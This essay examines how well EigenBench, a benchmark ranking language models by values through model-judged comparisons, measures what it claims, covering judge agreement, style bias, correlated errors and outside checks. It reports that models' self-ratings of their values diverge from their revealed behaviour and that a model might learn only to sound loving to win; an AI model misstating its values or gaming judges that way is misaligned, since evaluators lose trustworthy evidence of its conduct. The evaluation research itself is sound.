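Noise could produce this result, which looks even better for the models. Each person judged only about 50 prompts, so each human row is a rough estimate. The distance between two people includes the errors of two rough estimates, while the distance between a person and a model includes only one if the model's row comes from the much larger main experiment.

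A judge with weak preferences also has an advantage on this measure. In the running example's first trust matrix, judges A and B each favour themselves, while judge C has no preferences and gives everyone a third. The distance between A and B is 0.571, but C is only 0.476 from each of them.

In the real data, the consensus kindness scores are 0.19 away from giving all eight models equal weight, which would express no opinion. The typical distance between a person and a model judge is larger, at 0.313. We can't tell from this comparison whether people and model judges would put the eight models in the same order.

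The sample was also small, and some of the seven people had helped write the paper. A more convincing test would use more people from outside the project, have the models judge the same pairs of answers, and report how often the models' verdicts matched the people's. It should also include a flat row as a baseline.

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) made a more careful comparison of this kind in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, using marks instead of choices. Three people and five language models marked 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. The table shows the average correlation between two judges' marks.

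| What they marked | Two people | Two models | A person and a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable language | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 |
| Invented information | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 |
| Meeting the task's requirements | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 |

Only the task's requirements, in the last row, could be checked objectively, and there the models agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with one another. On the other two criteria, the models agreed among themselves as much as people did, but agreed with people only 58% to 66% as much. Averaging two models was enough to match a human marker on the requirements, but Mukherjee and colleagues estimate that no number of similar models would be enough on the other two criteria.

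These results don't directly contradict the *EigenBench* test, because judges can disagree about single answers and still agree about which models are better on average. But they give us less reason to take the success on GPQA as a sign that the kindness scores are sound. The evidence is also limited, since it includes only one checkable criterion, and the gap was large in Bengali but almost absent in Telugu.

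### Changing a model on purpose

Another way to test a measure is to change a model in a known direction and check whether its score changes as expected. Chang and colleagues started with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. One version had been fine-tuned on a constitution describing a loving character, and another received that constitution as part of its instructions. They ranked those two versions, the original model, and three other small models by the same constitution.

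| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructed to be loving | 1579 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to be loving | 1573 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1468 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1447 |
| Mistral 7B | 1434 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 1426 |

The two altered versions scored about 150 points above the original, moving from last place to the top. All three versions share the same base model, so this is good evidence that training and instructions affect the score. But a model that had only learned to sound loving might have risen just as far.

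The altered versions also served as judges. Their scores sum to 52% of the trust, so they had slightly more influence on the result than the other four models combined. If they favour answers in their own style, EigenTrust amplifies that preference. Recomputing the scores with only the other four models as judges would show how much this matters, and it requires no new data.

In a larger experiment, Chang and colleagues gave each of five models five sets of instructions: neutral, utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate. Differences between the models' average scores accounted for 21% of the variance in kindness scores, and differences within each model accounted for the other 79%. The models evidently have some tendencies that persist across instructions. But a score describes a model together with its instructions, so a company that deploys the model with different instructions can't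 assume the score still applies.

### What models claim and what they do

Asking the models about their values would take much less work than collecting 30,000 comparisons. Chang and colleagues asked each of the eight models to rate from 1 to 7 how strongly it agreed with each criterion. The rank correlation between these ratings and the *EigenBench* scores is 0.41 for kindness, −0.16 for conservatism and −0.04 for deep ecology.

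Grok 4 gave itself a perfect 7 for kindness but came sixth in the kindness ranking. Claude 4 Sonnet gave itself the lowest rating for kindness and conservatism and tied for the lowest on deep ecology, but ranked third, second and fourth. Every model's average rating was above the midpoint of the scale for all three constitutions, so the models may tend to agree with whatever principles they are shown.

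This mismatch is a reason not to use self-ratings instead of comparisons, but it doesn't show that the comparisons are right. Agreeing with a principle is different from following it, and with only eight models the correlations are imprecise. Still, such gaps are common. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites several studies from 2025 in which models' stated values differed from those their choices revealed.

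A ranking based on choices should at least predict other choices. In a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety, a researcher who signs as Tim tested this with 43,960 questions that each set two values against each other. The 3,302 values include "copyright respect" and "dramatic craft". For each language model, he used a Bradley-Terry fit to rank the values by how strongly the model's answers expressed them. The values are the candidates, and the model's own choices are the results.

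He fitted the ranking to 90% of the questions and used it to predict the outcomes of the rest. The predictions were right 88.1% of the time for Grok 4 and 85.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 62.4% for o4-mini, where guessing would give 50%. This test shows which models a value ranking describes well and which it describes poorly.

A harder test used longer conversations, run by an automated auditor that scored how strongly the model expressed each value. Tim chose the four models with the best predictions and 20 pairs of values with large predicted differences. Under these favourable conditions, the rankings usually predicted which value the model would express more strongly, but were less consistent at predicting which of two models would lean further towards a given value.

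The rankings were of almost no use for predicting refusals. Tim took requests that models sometimes refuse and reworded them to appeal to a value that the model ranked highly. This generally made no difference, except with Grok 4 on a set of machine-written requests, and that result could be due to chance. He suggests that training can give models something like fixed rules, which override their other values in these cases. The experiments were small and he calls the post an interim note, but they suggest that a ranking from ordinary conversations may not apply where a model follows a rule instead of weighing values against each other.

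Levine also acknowledges in the slides that behaviour reveals values "imperfectly". *EigenBench* measures typical behaviour, but its purpose is to learn about the values behind it. A model could give kind answers to r/AskReddit questions for many reasons, some of which might not hold when more is at stake.

### Style and substance

Strengths in a Bradley-Terry fit reflect anything that reliably affects the choices, whether or not it relates to the criterion. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, studied this on Compar:IA, a French government website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. They used about 137,000 votes on 116 models, excluding ties. They added terms to the usual fit for formatting, length, readability, sentence structure and variety of vocabulary, to estimate how strongly each is associated with winning after allowing for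 which models wrote the answers.

An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning, or about 18 Elo points. The same difference in variety of vocabulary was associated with 17% higher odds, or 27 points. Length was associated with 8% higher odds, but long answers also tend to contain more lists and bold text, so the separate effects are hard to estimate.

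Adjusting for all the features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. GPT-OSS 120B fell 48 places and GPT-5.3 rose 43. A reader would expect much smaller changes from most leaderboards' error bars, because error bars don't account for the choice of whether to adjust.

The evidence doesn't support treating the adjusted ranking as the true one. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the raw and adjusted rankings with seven tests of ability that don't depend on votes. The raw ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the broadest test, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the fully adjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.64. Adjusting for formatting alone lowered the correlation slightly on all seven tests, although each difference was small enough to be due to chance.

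One explanation is that good models also format their answers well, so removing the effect of formatting removes some real quality. Another is that voters just like bold text. Either would produce the same votes. Zilinskas and colleagues say that telling them apart requires an experiment that changes the presentation but not the content. Until someone runs one, they recommend publishing both rankings together.

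Their voters were people, and the effect may be larger or smaller with language-model judges. But *EigenBench* has the same problem. If its judges see longer or more polished answers as kinder, the score will partly reflect length and polish, and nothing in the trust matrix will show it.

### Why agreement among judges can't settle it

If the kindest models also write the longest and warmest answers, a panel that prefers long, warm answers gives the same verdicts as one that recognises kindness. We cannot tell the two panels apart from their verdicts alone, however many we collect.

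High agreement can be a bad sign, because it can mean that the judges make the same errors. If five judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, any two of them agree on 58% of comparisons, and the majority is right 84% of the time. If they always make the same errors, they agree on every comparison, but the majority is right only 70% of the time.

Real panels fall between these extremes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested judges on pairs of answers with trusted labels and measured how often they erred together. Ten judges based on five small open-weight models provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. Three stronger judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were more accurate but shared more of their errors. They averaged 92% accuracy on 400 pairs from RewardBench, a general test of judging, but their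 errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Using judges from different companies didn't help, since their errors were about as strongly correlated as those of three Gemini models.

On a set of 300 pairs about safety, the same three judges were right 71% of the time on average, but their majority vote was right only 68% of the time. A mixed panel of six strong judges and five weaker ones, whose errors overlapped less, had the best majority vote on this set, at 71%. On RewardBench, though, the three strong judges alone did better than the mixed panel. So a more varied panel provides more independent evidence, but doesn't always give better verdicts.

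Margalit and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.61 between the marks of their 12 judges, which they treat as a measure of reliability, not validity. The stability of *EigenBench* scores across changes to the prompts or the wording of a constitution is also a measure of reliability, not validity.

### What outside evidence can show

Separating a shared bias from the truth requires information that doesn't come from the judges. Hossain and colleagues recommend a small set of trusted examples, which can show how accurate each judge is and which mistakes the judges share. In one of their tests, 100 examples labelled by people were enough to choose between ways of combining the votes. The choice was a plain majority vote on all eight data sets, so the examples were mainly useful as a check on more complicated methods.

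Controlled edits can test for a specific bias without anyone labelling answers as kind or unkind. We could add bold text and extra length to a set of answers without changing what they offer the user, then ask the judges to compare each edited answer with its original. If the edited versions usually win, the judges are rewarding presentation. We could also remove the caring content while keeping the length and formatting the same. If the judges don't then prefer the originals, their scores aren't measuring kindness. These tests only cover biases that someone has thought of.

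Comparing a model's verdicts with people's can reveal biases in the model that nobody thought to look for, provided that people don't share them. Mukherjee and colleagues point out that a model looks better when its marks are compared with the average of several people's marks than with one person's, because the average is less noisy. To compare the model and a person fairly, they set one person aside and compare both that person's marks and the model's with the average of the other two people's.

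When people disagree about what kindness requires, a trusted set records one group's standard, and a high correlation with it means only that the judges share that standard. Researchers who use such a set should say who labelled it and how often those people disagreed with one another.
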